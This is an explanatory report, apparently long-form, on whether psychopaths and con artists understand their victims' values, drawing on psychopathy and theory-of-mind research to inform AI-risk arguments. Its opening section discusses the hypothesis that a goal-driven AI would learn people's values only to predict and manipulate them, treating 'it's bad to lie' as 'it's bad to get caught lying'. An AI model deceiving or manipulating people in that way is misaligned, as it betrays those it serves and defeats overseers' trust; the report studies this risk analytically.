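# Do psychopaths and con artists understand their victims' values? The human evidence and what it implies for AI

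## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, shallow emotion, manipulativeness and, often, impulsive antisocial behaviour. Con artists and people with many of these traits are the usual examples of people who read others well enough to exploit them but care very little about them. Psychologists have argued over such people since the 1940s. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used them as an example because they seem to show that a mind can understand what people value without being moved by it.

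The argument behind the comparison is that an AI system with a goal of its own, working among people, will do better if it can predict what they will do and sometimes get them to act differently. What people value explains a good deal of how they behave, so the system has a practical reason to learn about their values, but no such reason to care about them. For example, knowing that a woman badly wants to keep her house is equally useful to someone who means to protect it and someone who means to take it.

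Psychopaths are offered as proof that this can happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the comparison explicitly in *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. They argue that lecturing a sociopath on ethics, for however long, achieves nothing if neither morality nor empathy motivates the listener.

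Many people have the opposite intuition, that real understanding brings concern with it. On this view, a mind sharp enough to fully grasp how much someone is suffering would have to care. Another page of the supplement, *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, describes this view and rejects it, using curiosity as its example. Humans investigate odd things because finding out is a pleasure. A machine could instead estimate how valuable a piece of information is likely to be and seek it whenever the estimate is high enough, without feeling any pleasure. The page extends this reasoning, that the useful work can be done without the emotion, to most of human psychology.

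That shows at most that understanding can exist without concern. How likely this is in an AI system depends on how developers build it. A February 2026 essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), concedes that today's language models are not ruthless, because they get most of their ability from imitating humans, who mostly aren't ruthless either. It warns about systems that search for whatever actions achieve an objective. In such a system, it argues, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

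An agent of that sort has to know which lies people would notice and resent, but the argument leaves open whether it also has to know why people mind being lied to. If exploiting people takes only a feel for their weaknesses, a very successful manipulator, human or artificial, could know almost nothing about what its victims care about. Its success would then be poor evidence that it had learned their values. But if good manipulation needs a detailed grasp of those values, the manipulator already has most of the knowledge a friend would need and lacks only the motive. We can check this only in human exploiters, though researchers' measurements of them are patchy and the terms need some care.

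### Psychopathy and the dark traits

The main instrument for measuring psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991 and which clinicians use mainly with offenders. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, for a total of 0 to 40. The usual cut-off for calling someone a psychopath is 30, according to *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), though some researchers use 25 to identify a milder, "subclinical" level.

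Eighteen of the items fall into four facets:

| Facet | What the rater scores |
|---|---|
| Interpersonal | glib charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, conning and manipulation |
| Affective | lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness, refusal to accept responsibility |
| Lifestyle | impulsivity, irresponsibility, proneness to boredom, living off others, no realistic long-term goals |
| Antisocial | poor control of behaviour, early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, revoked release, a varied criminal record |

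The interpersonal facet, which includes charm, lying and conning, contributes at most 8 points, so someone who scores zero on it can still total 32 and exceed the cut-off. Low interpersonal scores are common in some offender groups. The 262 offenders in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* averaged 0.98 on the interpersonal facet and 3.23 on the affective one, each out of 8.

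The affective facet has a different weakness: raters disagree about it. Graupman, Miller and Kosson (2025), in *Comparing Psychopathy Subgroups Based on Restricted and Unrestricted Offender Samples*, studied 1,438 men in a county jail in the American Midwest and had a second rater score some of them independently. Agreement on the total score was excellent, at .91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the affective facet it was .63, the lowest of the four facets, and among men who scored 27 or more in total it dropped to .45. Some of that drop is expected because the men in this group have similar scores. The disagreement still matters because the affective facet includes callousness, the most important trait for the comparison with AI.

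Psychopathy also comes in degrees. *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy* calls "a psychopath" technically a misnomer, because the traits shade into ordinary personality without a break. Estimates of how common psychopathy is therefore depend on which instrument researchers use and where they draw the line. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates from about 1% to 4.5% for adults in general and from 10% to 35% for prisoners. The 4.5% comes from Sanz-García and colleagues, who pooled 16 samples totaling 11,497 people. In the samples assessed with the PCL-R or a version of it, the figure was only 1.2%.

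Researchers also dispute whether antisocial behaviour belongs in the definition of psychopathy. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern concept, defined it mainly by emotional poverty behind a normal-looking surface, and thought many psychopaths never commit a crime. Hare's checklist, which he developed in prisons, gives more weight to crime. Critics, notably Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke, reply that psychopathy may lead to a criminal record, but that counting the record as a symptom confuses what people are like with what they have done. Vitacco (2007), in *Psychopathy*, defends the broader definition. He quotes an observation that every person in Cleckley's case histories broke the law repeatedly, and cites evidence that callous traits and antisocial tendencies share genetic roots. But he does not treat criminality as central, and points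 out that raters can score the antisocial items on the checklist's short version without any evidence of crime.

This dispute matters for the study of manipulation because a scale that adds points for revoked parole will tend to give higher scores to people who have been caught. Manipulators who were never caught may read others better.

A more basic criticism concerns the claim, common in popular accounts, that psychopathy is a known brain defect. Larsen, in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, reports that 64% of the 791 effects in structural brain-scan studies using Hare's checklists were null, while review articles on average reported only about 9% null results. If Larsen is right, a high checklist score describes how a person behaves and comes across, and nobody has reliably found a brain defect that would explain it.

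Outside prisons, psychologists mostly use questionnaires and speak of the dark triad. *The Dark Triad of personality* (Paulhus and Williams, 2002) introduced the term for narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cynical, calculating and manipulative approach to other people) and psychopathy below the clinical level. Among the 245 students it tested, scores on the three traits had correlations between .25 and .50, so the traits overlap but are distinct. Adding everyday sadism, the enjoyment of cruelty in ordinary life, makes a dark tetrad. Other researchers look for what the dark traits have in common, which they call the dark factor, or D. They define it as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit at other people's expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so.

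Results from questionnaires can't be assumed to hold for the PCL-R, or vice versa. Graupman and colleagues note that self-reports and clinicians' ratings of the core interpersonal and affective features correlate only modestly. A student who ticks "I like to manipulate people" and an inmate with a PCL-R score of 33 may have little in common.

### Understanding, feeling and caring

The word "empathy" covers at least two abilities. Cognitive empathy is working out correctly what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is feeling something of what the other person feels. Cognitive empathy overlaps with theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and emotions to others. Psychologists measure theory of mind with tasks that have right and wrong answers. In one widely used task, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word for the state of mind they show. Song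 and colleagues warn that the term "affective theory of mind" is confusing, because it means judging what someone feels, not sharing the feeling.

Caring means being moved by another person's values or welfare for their own sake, as opposed to using them as information. Sharing someone's feelings doesn't guarantee caring about them. *What is Sympathy?* (2022) distinguishes sympathy from both affective empathy and the distress people feel when they face someone else's suffering, and this distress can lead a person to avoid the sufferer as easily as to approach them. People can also care about others without sharing their feelings. *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* discusses an example from the psychologist Paul Bloom, who finds it weird to talk of empathy for millions of malaria victims but perfectly normal to talk of concern for them.

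In the popular picture, a psychopath has good cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, and does not care about others. The claim about cognitive empathy is empirical, and it is doubtful. Song and colleagues pooled 42 studies and found that people with more psychopathic traits do worse on theory-of-mind tasks.

### Three things a manipulator might know

Even a perfect score on such tasks would not show that a manipulator understands a victim's values. He could recognize that she is frightened, or that she holds a false belief, without knowing what matters to her. This report uses its own division of what a manipulator might know about a person's values into influence knowledge, verdict knowledge and knowledge of reasons. Psychologists have no standard version of this division, and the studies in this area were not designed to test it.

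Suppose a fraudster has got to know an eighty-year-old widow. She has savings, two grown children and a plan to leave most of her money to her church. He wants the money for himself.

Influence knowledge is knowing what will get a particular person to act as one wants. The fraudster has noticed that his victim warms to anyone who knew her husband, never rings the bank, and decides quickly when someone mentions the vicar. He knows that a forged letter about an urgent appeal for the church roof will get a cheque from her by Friday. He could have learned all this by trying one approach after another and keeping whatever worked, without any idea of what the church means to her.

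Verdict knowledge is knowing which acts or outcomes a person or a society approves of or condemns. He knows that she would call the letter theft and that a court would agree. He also knows that she would think it shameful to cut her children out completely. He can therefore work out what to hide and how to make a proposal look decent, so he suggests setting a little aside for the children.

Knowledge of reasons is knowing why people value something, how they rank it, and what they would say about a new case. Perhaps she wants to repay members of the congregation who sat with her husband while he was dying, or perhaps she was married in the building and wants it to stay standing. She would write the same will for either reason, and the fraudster would get his cheque. The difference shows only when circumstances change. Suppose the diocese sells the building and merges the parish with another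 across town. If she is grateful to the people, she will want the money to go to their new parish. If she loved the building, she may prefer to leave everything to her children after all. Someone could work this out before asking her if they knew her reasons, but not if they knew only which letters she responds to.

These kinds of knowledge overlap. If a swindler finds out why she gives, he can use the reason in his pitch, so it becomes influence knowledge too. Someone who understands her reasons will also guess many of her verdicts correctly. But the ability to influence her or predict her verdicts is much weaker evidence of understanding her reasons. People make this weaker inference when they see a manipulator succeed and conclude that he must have understood his victim deeply.

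The division does not include caring. The fraudster could know everything about the widow and her church and still take the money, while a neighbour who is devoted to her might get the question about the merged parish completely wrong.

### Psychopaths and con artists are different groups

It would be convenient if the laboratory evidence on psychopathy and the record of confidence tricks described the same people. Mostly they don't.

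Graupman and colleagues sorted their 1,438 inmates by the pattern of their facet scores. Only 184, about one in eight, fitted a profile they label callous-conning. Another 293 were high on all four facets, and the rest had moderate or low scores. Among the 574 men with totals of 27 or more, the prominent types included a manipulative one and an explosive one marked by aggression and impulsiveness. In earlier work that the researchers review, the manipulative group had the most convictions for fraud. The smooth manipulator in the AI argument is therefore one type among several. Even a full score for conning reflects only a habit of deceiving people, however well or badly the deceptions work, so there is no good reason to think that most people with psychopathy are skilled manipulators.

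There is also little reason to assume that con artists are psychopaths, since hardly anyone has checked. *Profiling the Fraudster*, an evidence review for the UK Home Office, found little research since the 1970s and 80s on people who commit fraud. It broadly supports the traditional picture of the fraudster as an older, employed, well-educated man who started offending late. Such a man would score few PCL-R points for juvenile delinquency.

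The few studies that measured psychopathic traits in fraudsters disagree. Haapasalo (1994), in *Types of Offense Among the Cleckley Psychopaths*, found that among 92 male offenders, those who scored high on a psychopathy checklist had fraud-related convictions more often than the others, but warned of circular reasoning. The checklist itself gives points for lying and conning. *The Psychological Profile of White-collar Offenders* (2012) also reports that white-collar offenders scored higher on some psychopathic traits than other offenders did. *Pretending to Be Better Than They Are?* (2021) reports the opposite for imprisoned fraudsters, who rated themselves lower on psychopathy than a control group did and higher on taking other people's perspectives. These self-ratings are hard to rely on because, as the title suggests, the fraudsters may have described themselves too favorably.

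All of these offenders had also been caught. If a laboratory study finds that inmates with high PCL-R scores misread other people, we can infer little from it about swindlers who have never been arrested. A swindler's success with a widow is also weak evidence of what people with psychopathy understand, unless someone has measured his psychopathic traits.

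## Can people with psychopathy tell what others think and feel?

The neuroscientist James Blair is the best-known defender of the scientific version of the popular view. He argues that people with psychopathy feel little when they see someone in distress, and so have trouble learning to connect harmful acts with the distress they cause. But he thinks they are fairly good at working out what is going on in another person's mind. In a narrower form of the theory, they may misjudge what others feel but still correctly judge their beliefs and intentions.

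In *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022) ask how people who don't fully grasp emotional experiences can be so good at manipulating others. Psychologists call this the emotion paradox. If Blair's theory is right, people with psychopathy manipulate others using cognitive empathy, which they still have.

Some experiments support him. In *Theory of Mind, Social Desirability, and Unlikely Symptom Reporting*, Nentjes, Bernstein and colleagues asked 42 psychopathic offenders, 40 other offenders and 26 non-offenders to work out what characters in short stories were thinking. The groups did equally well. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a review, describes Lockwood and colleagues' study of 110 young British adults. Those with more psychopathic traits shared other people's feelings less but were no worse at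 taking their perspective. Those with more autistic traits showed the opposite pattern.

Other experiments have gone against Blair, and to see why they disagree it helps to know what the tests involve.

### What the tests ask people to do

In the eyes test, people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose one of four words to match each. Doing well takes a good vocabulary and some skill at reading expressions. The photographs show no situation to reason about, and people can answer without separating their own point of view from anyone else's. Some researchers therefore think the test measures emotion recognition and not theory of mind. The two may be fairly distinct skills. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* cites a pooled analysis of 38 studies and 13,082 people, in which those with more cognitive empathy were only slightly better at recognizing emotions in faces.

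Faux pas stories require more of the reader. Suppose a man tells a new colleague that the painting in the lobby is hideous, not knowing that she painted it. To recognize the faux pas, the reader has to understand both what he doesn't know and how she will take the remark.

People can understand what others think without understanding what they feel, or the reverse. In 2004 Dolan and Fullam gave a set of theory-of-mind tests to 89 men with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based on persistent rule-breaking, impulsivity and aggression, and to 20 other men. They used a short version of Hare's checklist to identify the psychopathic men among the 89. The groups did not differ on the basic tests. *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) reports that the psychopathic men also recognized and understood faux pas, but had a poorer grasp of how people felt afterwards.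 That fits the narrower form of Blair's theory. However, *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021) cites the same experiment as evidence about antisocial personality disorder in general, so psychopathy may not explain the difference.

Tests that use film clips come closest to ordinary life. In the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition, people watch a 15-minute film of a dinner party and answer questions about what the characters think, feel and intend. They have to follow several people at once and remember what happened earlier in the evening. The party is white and middle-class, and Chang and colleagues warn that viewers from other backgrounds may do badly because the setting is unfamiliar, which is a real concern when the viewers are prisoners.

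### How large is the deficit?

Song and colleagues combined results from all these kinds of test, using 142 estimates from 42 studies with 7,463 participants. People with more psychopathic traits tended to do worse, with a pooled correlation of −.126 between traits and performance. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from −.168 to −.083, so the true average is unlikely to be zero.

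The effect is small. Psychopathic traits account for 1.6% of the variation in performance (the square of the correlation). In equal-sized groups of people with and without psychopathy, a correlation of this size would correspond to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation between the averages (d = 0.25). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with psychopathy would have the better score about 43% of the time. Song and colleagues cite earlier meta-analyses that found larger effects, equivalent to correlations of about .5 for schizophrenia and .28 for major depression. The deficit in depression is therefore about twice as large, yet people with depression are not usually described as unable to understand other minds.

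Song and colleagues also broke the estimate down by type of participant, trait and task:

| Group of estimates | Correlation with performance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everything pooled | −.126 | −.168 to −.083 |
| Community samples | −.170 | −.218 to −.123 |
| Prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions | −.107 | −.237 to .023 |
| Tasks about thoughts, beliefs and intentions | −.146 | −.236 to −.056 |
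| Tasks about feelings | −.118 | −.163 to −.071 |
| Interpersonal and affective traits | −.130 | −.191 to −.069 |
| Lifestyle and antisocial traits | −.112 | −.192 to −.033 |

The narrower form of Blair's theory predicts a clear deficit in judging feelings and little or none in judging thoughts. Song and colleagues found about the same deficit in both, if anything slightly larger for thoughts. The type of test also made little difference. The estimate was −.134 for studies that used the eyes test and −.122 for the others. It was −.112 for tasks that meet a strict definition of theory of mind, which requires people to represent a mental state and keep it apart from their own.

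Interpersonal and affective traits were linked to worse performance than lifestyle and antisocial traits were. The difference was statistically significant, but at .018 it is too small to matter in practice. Its direction still does not fit the idea that people with the charming, conning kind of psychopathy are especially good at telling what others think and feel.

The row for prisons and other institutions covers most of the people with severe psychopathy. Its interval includes zero and also a deficit nearly twice the size of the overall estimate, so on that evidence alone, psychopathic offenders might have no deficit or one that large. The estimate for institutions does not differ significantly from the one for community samples. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the deficit may be much larger than average for some groups of people or kinds of task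 and absent for others.

Most of the studies were too small to settle the question on their own. Song and colleagues calculated that the median study had about a 22% chance of detecting an effect of the size they found. A study needs about 388 participants to have an 80% chance, and many of the prison studies had fewer than 100. *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy*, a brain-scanning study that found no overall behavioural deficit, compared 11 imprisoned psychopaths with 18 healthy people.

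We should expect null results from samples like these even if the deficit is real. They do rule out a large deficit, because even a study of 50 people would nearly always detect one as big as that found in schizophrenia.

This explains how two reviews of much the same literature could reach different conclusions. Chang and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy have intact cognitive theory of mind, because study after study had found no difference in performance. Song and colleagues pooled the results and found a small deficit. Pooling is the better method when most studies are this weak, because counting non-significant results will miss almost any small effect.

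Individual prison studies still disagree. Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, gave the eyes test to 204 inmates of a Spanish prison and rated them on the PCL-R and on a second instrument that gives less weight to antisocial behaviour. They expected cognitive empathy to be preserved, and they found no clear link between psychopathy and test scores in either direction. Inmates with higher scores on the lifestyle facet seemed to do slightly better on the test, but this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age, since younger inmates did better. With a sample this size, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a correlation of −.126, so its result is compatible with the pooled estimate.

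Brook and Kosson (2013) found the opposite in 103 male offenders in the United States. In a test of empathic accuracy, the men tried to work out other people's emotions from short scenarios, and those with higher PCL-R scores were less accurate. Critics of Blair often cite this result, but it concerns feelings, so on its own it doesn't count against the narrower form of his theory.

### Feeling less, or understanding less?

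People with a small deficit in cognitive empathy could still have a much larger one in affective empathy. Campos and colleagues examined both in a much larger meta-analysis of 477 records and 142,692 participants. They reported group differences as g, which, like d, is measured in standard deviations. People high in psychopathy scored 0.22 lower than others on cognitive empathy and 0.40 lower on affective empathy. Antisocial groups showed the reverse pattern, with a gap of 0.43 on cognitive empathy and 0.11 on affective empathy.

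So Blair seems to be right that psychopathy impairs affective empathy more than cognitive empathy, but wrong that cognitive empathy is intact. The cognitive gap of 0.22 is close to the 0.25 implied by Song and colleagues' estimate, although the two meta-analyses are not independent because they share some studies. The finding about antisocial groups is less certain. Winter, Spengler and colleagues (2017), in *Social cognition in aggressive offenders*, tested 29 men with a history of serious assault and found weaker empathic responses to videos of suffering but normal theory of mind, which is the pattern Blair expects of psychopathy.

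Campos and colleagues also separated traits that Song and colleagues had to combine. Callous traits had the strongest negative correlations with empathy, at −.34 to −.46 for affective empathy and about −.26 for cognitive empathy. Some of this is probably because callousness and empathy questionnaires both include questions about indifference to others' feelings. Manipulative and grandiose traits had a correlation of −.16 with cognitive empathy. Boldness, a mix of social confidence, fearlessness and resistance to stress, had essentially no correlation with it (.03).

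Boldness may therefore be the trait that marks a skilled manipulator. Campos and colleagues cite a study in which people with higher overall psychopathy scores were worse at telling real emotional expressions from fake ones, while bolder people were good at judging genuine smiles. But on average, bold people are only as good as everyone else at telling what others think and feel. Researchers also dispute whether boldness is part of psychopathy, and the PCL-R does not measure it directly.

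Burghart and Mier's meta-analysis covers 15,016 people but is less useful here because it relies entirely on self-reports. It reports correlations with psychopathy of −.29 for empathic concern and −.22 for perspective taking. The questionnaire behind these figures includes items on, for example, whether people try to look at everyone's side of a disagreement. Someone who never tries may still be able to. People with psychopathic traits may also be poor judges of their own inner lives, as Burghart and Mier found that they had somewhat more trouble than others identifying and describing their own feelings. Chang and colleagues found that parents and teachers of young people with callous traits report a larger deficit in cognitive empathy than the young people themselves do.

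### Harder tasks

Chang and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree partly because their tasks differ in difficulty. In an experiment they describe by Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues, adults with psychopathy could say which object a cartoon character loved, but had trouble working out whether one character loved the same thing as another. In Sharp and Vanwoerden's study using the dinner-party film, adolescents with many callous traits were worse than others at judging what the characters felt. Studies that found no deficit in judging feelings tended to use simple cartoons with at most three frames.

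One possible reason is that people with psychopathy have to work harder to tell what others think and feel. Chang and colleagues cite a brain-scanning study in which people with psychopathy judged feelings as accurately as other people, but with more activity in brain regions that process social and emotional information. The extra effort might be enough to interpret a cartoon but not to understand people at a dinner party. Chang and colleagues call this explanation speculative, and the study had only 14 people in each group.

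*Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, a more recent study, used the film to test how often 92 healthy adults read too little or too much into what a character does. Those who scored higher on meanness, which covers callousness and cruelty, read too much into it less often. PsyPost's *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind reading ability* suggests that mean people may be unusually accurate readers of others, which would help them to exploit people, but notes that most of the participants were young and female. A reduction in one kind of error in a single group of healthy volunteers is weak evidence compared with 42 studies. Mean people may simply speculate less about what others have in mind.

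### Having the ability and using it

All these tests involve telling people to think about someone else's mind, an instruction nobody gives them in ordinary life. A person may be able to work out what others think and feel when asked, but rarely do so otherwise. Researchers call perspective taking explicit when people do it on instruction, and implicit when it happens without instruction or intention.

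Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) tested both kinds in prison inmates, using a task that Chang and colleagues describe in detail. On each trial, the inmate sees a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a human figure (the avatar) standing in it. The inmate can see every dot, but the avatar sees only those in front of it. The inmate is asked either how many dots the avatar sees or how many the inmate sees. If two dots are in front of the avatar and one is behind it, the answer to the first question is two. The answer to the second is three, and what the avatar sees is irrelevant.

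Most people can't ignore the avatar completely. They take longer to answer "three" when the avatar sees only two than when it sees all three. The delay suggests that they work out the avatar's view without meaning to, and that this view interferes with reporting their own.

Inmates with more psychopathic traits did about as well as the others when asked about the avatar's view, so they could take its perspective on request. When they were asked about their own view, the avatar slowed them down significantly less than it did the others. Drayton and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy do not take others' perspectives automatically.

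An important strength of the design is that inmates with high scores should have done worse if they were bored, slow or unable to follow the instructions. Instead, they were better at ignoring something irrelevant. But the avatar may draw people's attention to the wall it faces, as an arrow would, without anyone thinking about what it sees. If so, these inmates may have been less distractible rather than less inclined to consider other minds. Chang and colleagues mention evidence that people with psychopathy have wider difficulties in attending to several streams of information at once. Their support for the experiment is not independent, since Baskin-Sommers is an author of both papers.

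Meffert and colleagues (2013) found a similar contrast in the brain. They scanned 18 people with psychopathy and a control group in three stages. First, the participants watched short films of two hands touching in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. Meffert explained that they were to watch as they would one of their favourite films (press release, in Therapy Toronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*). They then watched again while trying to imagine what the person in the film felt. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in the same ways, to find out which brain areas responded when they felt the touch themselves.

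The researchers used these measurements to check how far watching someone else's pain involved the same brain areas as participants feeling pain themselves. The participants with psychopathy showed less overlap than the control group when they simply watched, but their overlap became much more like the control group's when they tried to imagine the other person's feelings.

Chang and colleagues treat this as evidence about working out what others feel. It seems closer to affective empathy, since the scans compared seeing an experience with having it. If so, sharing others' feelings may also depend partly on whether someone tries. Burghart and Mier describe a similar result from a study in which 22 parolees tried to increase their concern for people shown in pain in pictures. Activity rose in brain areas associated with affective empathy, even among parolees with high PCL-R ratings.

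*An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013) gives reason for caution. This larger study scanned 121 male inmates, including 37 with PCL-R scores of 30 or more, while they imagined other people in pain. Inmates who scored higher on the interpersonal and affective traits had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula, two regions active in emotion. Among the 37, scores on the same traits predicted the response in the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. The researchers concluded that imagining another person in pain does not evoke empathy in people with psychopathy.

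We don't know which of these studies is closer to the truth about what people with psychopathy feel. Brain activity measures feeling only indirectly, and none of the studies shows that inmates who tried to empathize then cared about anyone. We have better evidence about whether people with psychopathy can tell what others think, because it comes from their behaviour. They usually do nearly as well as others when a task tells them to consider what someone else is thinking. The evidence that they seldom do this without being told comes from only a handful of studies and needs replication.

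### Reading people only when it pays

Chang and colleagues argue that, if the claim is right, it would explain how people with psychopathy can con others and still handle everyday relationships badly. A con gives them a reason to think about the victim's mind, much as an experimenter's instructions do, while an ordinary conversation does not. *Thinking about Others’ Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems and callous traits, similarly proposes that people with psychopathy take another person's perspective when it helps them reach a goal and ignore it otherwise. Drayton and colleagues add that this may spare them from thinking about how their actions affect others.

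Song and colleagues explain manipulation in psychopathy differently. They found a deficit on tasks about thoughts as well as feelings, so they doubt that manipulation depends on a sophisticated understanding of other minds. It may instead consist of shallow flattery and lies based on assumptions about what people think. They call for research on how often such attempts succeed, which the studies they pooled did not measure. The two explanations could apply to different people, or to the same person at different times.

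Someone who reads people only when it is useful to him would know some things about them very well and other things hardly at all. The fraudster from earlier has a reason to check whether the widow trusts him, whether she has spoken to her bank and which appeals get her to give him money. He has no reason to notice that she goes quiet when her sister comes up, unless he could use it to get money. Much of what people know about those close to them comes from noticing things like this over years, without looking for them. He would lack much of this knowledge, mostly about what matters to her apart from him.

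Someone who attends to others' feelings only on purpose also has to know when to do it. People who do it automatically may notice an unexpected change of mood, but he will miss it unless he already has a reason to check. He may also be slow. Campos and colleagues cite studies in which people high in psychopathy identified emotions accurately but took longer.

A person who lives by exploiting others might have a reason to study them nearly all the time, and could then learn a great deal about them, though how much would depend on what his schemes required. This goes well beyond the experiments, which measured reactions to pictures and short films and followed nobody over months or years.

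### What the tests leave out

All of these tests measure how well people can tell what someone is thinking or feeling at a particular moment, not what she values. In the eyes test, participants judge whether a stranger looks worried, but not what she is worried about or whether it would still matter to her next year. In the dinner party test, they answer questions about what the guests think, feel and intend that evening. Other researchers have studied moral judgments and first impressions of strangers' personalities, but theory-of-mind tasks don't test whether participants can tell what someone would give up for something else, or what she would say about a case she has never considered.

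Faux pas stories come closest to testing whether someone understands another person's values, since a reader can't see why the remark about the painting hurts without understanding that the woman cares about her work. But the story includes the crucial fact that she painted it, and almost anyone can guess the rest. A fraudster, by contrast, has to find out for himself why a widow is leaving her money to the church.

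## Do people with psychopathy know what others judge to be wrong?

The fraudster has verdict knowledge if he knows that the widow would call his forged letter theft. Researchers can test this more easily than knowledge of reasons, because they can describe an act and ask people whether it is wrong.

Most researchers who test moral judgment in people with psychopathy are interested in blame. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) cites scholars who think that people with psychopathy should be eligible for an insanity defence because they can't think rationally about moral problems. Others think that they know what is wrong and do it anyway. Both sides are arguing about what people with psychopathy themselves believe. A manipulator needs to know what other people believe, and few experiments have tested whether people with psychopathy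 know this.

### Moral rules and conventions

Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong even if the teacher allows it. Psychologists have built a test on this difference, called the moral/conventional task. They describe bad acts and ask whether each would still be wrong if someone in authority permitted it. They take a yes as a sign that the person sees the rule against the act as moral rather than conventional, and a no as a sign of the reverse.

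In 1995 Blair gave this task to a small sample of incarcerated offenders. The philosopher Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2013) that those with psychopathy did not separate the two kinds of rule as other people do. They treated nearly every rule as independent of authority.

Blair's findings seem to be the opposite of what his theory predicts. The theory implies that people with psychopathy never learn to treat causing distress as a special kind of wrong, so they should see hurting someone and parking on a double yellow line as both simply against the rules. If they see every rule as a convention, they should say that someone in authority could suspend any of them, but the psychopathic offenders said that almost none could be suspended.

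Blair thought the participants with psychopathy insisted that all rules deserve respect because they wanted to look reformed and hoped for early release. Other writers take the answers as sincere and suggest that people with psychopathy see all rules as moral rules.

If Blair is right, the offenders were trying to manipulate their assessors, and they did it badly. To seem normal, they should have said what most people would say, which is that a teacher can allow talking in class. Either they did not know most people would say this, or they misjudged what would impress an assessor.

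Later studies have only partly confirmed Blair's result. In one that Levy describes, young people high in psychopathy could tell moral transgressions from conventional ones, but could not reliably use authority to make the distinction. Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) found abnormalities in many areas of moral reasoning among juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits, and wondered why adults with such traits have fewer. Perhaps moral reasoning matures with age, or adults have become better at giving socially acceptable answers. The second possibility would also be a gain in verdict knowledge, because giving acceptable answers requires knowing what they are.

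The best-known challenge to Blair is *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* by Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012). They tested 109 incarcerated offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and changed the task so that trying to look virtuous would not improve an offender's score. As Levy describes it, they told the offenders that half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to decide which half. Anyone who called every act wrong would misclassify half of them.

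With this change, an offender's total psychopathy score no longer predicted how well he did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

Levy thinks this conclusion is premature because the change created a different task. Blair asked offenders whether they themselves thought an act would be wrong without a rule against it, whereas Levy reads Aharoni and colleagues as asking whether normal people would think so. That reading is plausible even if the instructions never mentioned normal people. Once offenders know that exactly half of the acts belong in each category, they know there are expected answers, and the sensible approach is to guess how most people would sort the list. An offender who privately thinks that hitting and talking in class are equally bad can't say so and still get a good score.

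Levy compares participants in the forced-choice test to an anthropologist who can predict what a community will call wrong without sharing its morals. Being able to pass this way is a serious flaw if the experiment is meant to show what offenders themselves believe. But a manipulator is in much the same position as the anthropologist. A fraudster benefits greatly from foreseeing that the widow, her children and a judge would all call forgery wrong, even if he doesn't agree. The forced-choice version is a better test of prediction than Blair's original, whether or not prediction amounts to understanding. People with high total psychopathy scores did about as well on it as anyone else.

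Levy also reports that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in the offenders' performance, which makes sense if they were working out how other people use moral language. Offenders who scored higher on the affective facet of the PCL-R, which covers callousness and lack of remorse, did worse. Levy suggests that when these offenders couldn't reason their way to an answer, they had to rely on their own reactions, which were a poor guide. If so, a callous person might predict people's verdicts well on acts he has often heard them condemn, but less well on unfamiliar ones.

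The task was also easier than real life. Participants were told what share of the acts other people would condemn, which a fraudster isn't told about his own options. The standard examples, such as hitting and hair-pulling, are so clear that small children get them right.

### Judging an act and choosing it

Moral dilemmas are harder cases. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find pulling the lever more acceptable than pushing the man, although each kills one person to save five. Psychologists call the choice that saves more lives utilitarian. Because people with psychopathy feel less empathy and guilt, many researchers expected them to be more willing to push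 the man.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), found no such difference. They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre, and to 35 healthy men. Men in all three groups were less willing to do harm when it meant physical contact with the victim. The psychopathic men did not choose the utilitarian option significantly more often than the others. Cima and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy understand right and wrong normally but do not care.

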